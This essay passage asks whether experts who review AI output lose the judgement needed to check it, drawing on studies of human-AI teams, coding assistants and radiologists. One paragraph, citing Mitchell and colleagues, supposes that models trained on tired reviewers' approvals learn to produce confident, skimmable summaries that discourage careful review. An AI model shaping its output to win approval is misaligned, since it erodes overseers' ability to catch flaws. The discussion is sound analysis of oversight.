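Much of this checking doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. Hall points out that formal rules can settle whether a mathematical proof is correct, while a prediction about a protein needs a laboratory test. Either check could show a scientist that the AI was wrong, even if the scientist's judgement had faded. The engineer with the thirty-page design has no such test, so she has to rely more on her own judgement.

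An expert working with AI may not do better than the AI alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites an analysis of 106 experiments in which people and AI worked together. On average, they did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together usually helped when the person was better than the AI, but when the AI was better, adding a person usually made the result worse. Most of the experiments used older and simpler AI, but one with GPT-4 had a similar result. Doctors scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with its help and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

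As AI improves, involving a person will probably make the result worse in more kinds of work. In those cases, a company might do better to drop human reviewers than to protect their skill. The same paper cites a review of 41 government policies that required people to oversee algorithms, which concluded that people largely could not provide the required oversight. If that is right, some reviewers have little checking ability to lose, and their employers already rely on it too much.

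But researchers could compare people with AI in those experiments because they knew the right answers. Before anyone can show that AI is better at spotting an over-engineered design, somebody has to decide which designs are over-engineered, and for now that means asking experts whose judgement is still good. AI can help people make such judgements too. In one experiment in the paper, weaker judges' accuracy rose from 60% to 88% after they heard AI models debate a question. However, the debaters had information that the judges lacked, and the benefit shrank or vanished in other settings.

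In Gamble's *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026), Codreanu expects that scientists will have to validate AI's results "at least in the short and medium term". Even if AI eventually takes over all the checking, companies will need experts until then, including some who can judge when the AI is ready.

### Skills that people gave up before

The engineer may reject more bad designs with AI than she did alone in 2020, even if she would now do worse without it. Her customers care only about the designs that reach them. On this view, unaided performance is the wrong thing to measure, and the history of technology suggests that losing the unaided skill need not do much harm.

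*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a large body of evidence that seems to support this. Its main source, *A meta-analysis of technology use and cognitive aging* (Benge and Scullin, 2025), combined 57 studies of 411,430 adults over 50. Those who used digital technology had less than half the odds of cognitive impairment (odds ratio 0.42, 95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.52). The link remained after adjustment for health, wealth and other differences between users and non-users.

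These studies measured whether older people who used digital technology in general were less likely to have conditions such as dementia, not whether an expert stays good at a task she has handed over. A retired accountant can have an excellent memory and not know how to calculate this year's tax allowances. The studies were also observational. People whose memory is failing may stop using computers, which would produce the same link even if computers did nothing for the brain. Benge and Scullin say researchers still need to work out which causes which.

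The reviews of calculators are more relevant, because they cover tests of the skill itself. The earlier review did find an exception among average fourth-grade pupils, where those who had used calculators were slightly worse at computation than those who had not. These children were about ten, so the result is closer to never-skilling than to an expert's decline.

Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) write in *AI as Part of Self* that people who handed mental work to tools often reorganised their work and specialised, without declining overall. But people can safely forget long division because calculators are almost always right, so hardly anyone has to check the answers. An engineer who lets AI write her designs still needs judgement to check them, and she used to practise that judgement by writing designs herself.

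### Whether directing AI is practice

Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, surveyed the same 95 professional engineers, all of whom used AI to program, in October 2024 and April 2025. Both times, about four-fifths of respondents said they spent less time writing code when they used AI. Over the six months, the balance of the engineers' work shifted modestly from designing, writing and restructuring code towards reviewing, testing and debugging it, though neither group of tasks changed significantly by itself.

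Vella and Blincoe think these categories miss part of the job, which they call "supervisory engineering work". An engineer directs the AI by explaining what she wants and trying again when it misinterprets the request. She evaluates the code it writes, often before the program is finished, and corrects it. This is much more active than watching dials in the industrial plants Bainbridge described. An engineer who rejects two of the AI's designs and explains what is wrong with them is using her judgement, and may be improving it.

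The share of engineers whose main concern about AI was maintainability, or how easy the code would be to change later, rose from 3% to 19% between the questionnaires, which fits this more hopeful account. No other concern's ranking changed significantly. Engineers may have been learning to notice faults such as redundant code. They may also have seen more bad code, since most of them changed which AI tools they used over that period.

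The study can't show whether anyone's judgement improved, because it relied entirely on what engineers said about their work. The questionnaires also asked about skills, but the paper doesn't report those answers. Not everyone became more careful. One engineer recalled using the tools six months earlier "a lot more cautiously with a lot more fact checking". The change could reflect well-founded trust in better tools or reduced effort. The share who said AI had worsened their concentration, mental effort or feedback rose from 14% to 27%, though most still felt more productive. If supervising AI is tiring, people may do less of it than they should.

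Agents that work for hours at a time have become common since early 2025, and an engineer may give them far fewer instructions than she gave the tools available then. Directing AI also gives her incomplete feedback, because she soon finds out whether it did what she asked but may not find out for years whether the task was worth doing.

### Better drafts and worse checking

Reviewers can become much worse at catching flaws while the work they approve gets better. Suppose AI writes 1,000 design documents a year for a company, and 200 of them are flawed. The company's engineers catch 160 of the flawed ones (80%) and approve the other 40. Five years later the AI has improved, and only 50 in 1,000 are flawed. The engineers now catch only 20 of those (40%), but they approve 30 flawed documents instead of 40.

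The decline still does harm. With their old judgement, the engineers would have approved only ten flawed designs, 20 fewer than they did. The company probably wouldn't notice, because its results have improved. If easier drafting led it to produce 4,000 documents a year, 120 flawed ones would get through, three times as many as at the start. The remaining flaws may also be more serious, or harder to see, than those the AI has stopped making.

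Better AI may sometimes worsen even the combined result of person and AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites an experiment in which recruiters with a better AI read applications less carefully, and performed worse, than recruiters with an AI that researchers had deliberately made imperfect. An employer that buys a better model can't assume that its staff will check the output as carefully as before.

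### Outages, unfamiliar cases and shared mistakes

The most obvious reason to keep an unaided skill, that the AI might stop working, is a weak one for most office work. An engineer can usually wait a few hours to review a design, and the support staff in Brynjolfsson's study worked faster during outages than they had before they had the AI. The reason is stronger for pilots and surgeons, who can't wait. It also applies when a tool disappears for good, as the Finnish accountants' software did.

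Unfamiliar cases are a better reason to think the decline matters, though AI has become good at many of them. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* lists new kinds of problem among the things people do better than AI, but much of its evidence dates from 2025 or earlier, and AI has since solved mathematical problems that nobody had managed to solve. A more lasting problem is that AI often lacks information it needs. RadPlan had no access to one patient's visa restrictions, for example, and even a more capable model would have needed somebody to supply them. In such cases the expert helps because she knows the patient or the office, even if the AI reasons better.

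Expertise also gives some protection when AI is wrong. In a study of breast scans that the same paper cites, radiologists were right about 80% of the time until a supposed AI gave them wrong suggestions. Their accuracy then fell to between 20% and 45%, and the more experienced radiologists were less affected. People who lost expertise might become easier to mislead, though the study compared people with different levels of experience and didn't follow anyone whose expertise declined.

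A human reviewer can also be valuable because she makes different mistakes from the AI. Suppose an AI reviewer catches 90 of 100 flawed documents and an engineer, working separately, catches 60. If she is as likely to catch the ten that the AI missed as any of the others, she will catch about six of them, leaving about four undetected. Adding her is worthwhile even though the AI is the better reviewer, provided she doesn't reject too many sound documents.

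Years of reading AI drafts might instead teach her to like whatever AI likes. She could still catch 60 of the 100 faults but miss all ten that the AI misses. Her score on an ordinary test would stay the same, but she would no longer add anything. A company that wants to know whether its reviewers still add anything should test them on the faults its AI misses.

Mitchell and colleagues describe how this could get worse over time. If tired reviewers approve confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, and developers train models on those approvals, the models may learn to produce more such summaries and plans, making careful review even less likely. Nobody has observed the whole cycle, but the possibility is a reason to doubt that better training alone will make up for careless reviewers.

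### Choosing what is worth making

A perfect checker could confirm that a design meets its goals, but somebody still has to choose the goals. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* distinguishes knowing what to want from being able to verify the result, and suggests that only the second is clearly at risk from lack of practice. The two are harder to separate in matters of taste. If an engineer no longer minds a thirty-page design for an office of forty people, what she wants has changed, and that makes her worse at checking designs.

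Scientists already let AI influence what they want to study. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who used ChatGPT. The scientists often asked it to propose what to investigate when they were exploring new directions, but when working on a specific question they usually supplied the idea themselves and asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it. They asked for clarification, checks or changes after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when the work needed more expertise. This suggests they kept some control, but the data come from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and can't show how well the scientists chose.

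In Codreanu's survey, nearly half of the scientists said AI encouraged safer, more incremental projects in their own work, even though most thought it was making their field more ambitious. Safer projects can be sensible, especially for a laboratory that can afford only a few experiments. Codreanu is optimistic that AI could help by scoring hypotheses for feasibility, novelty and expected value. But the scientists would still have to decide how much risk of failure to accept for more novelty. If they left that to the AI too, and it favoured safe ideas, their experiments might keep succeeding, and they would not learn from the results that they had passed over a better question.
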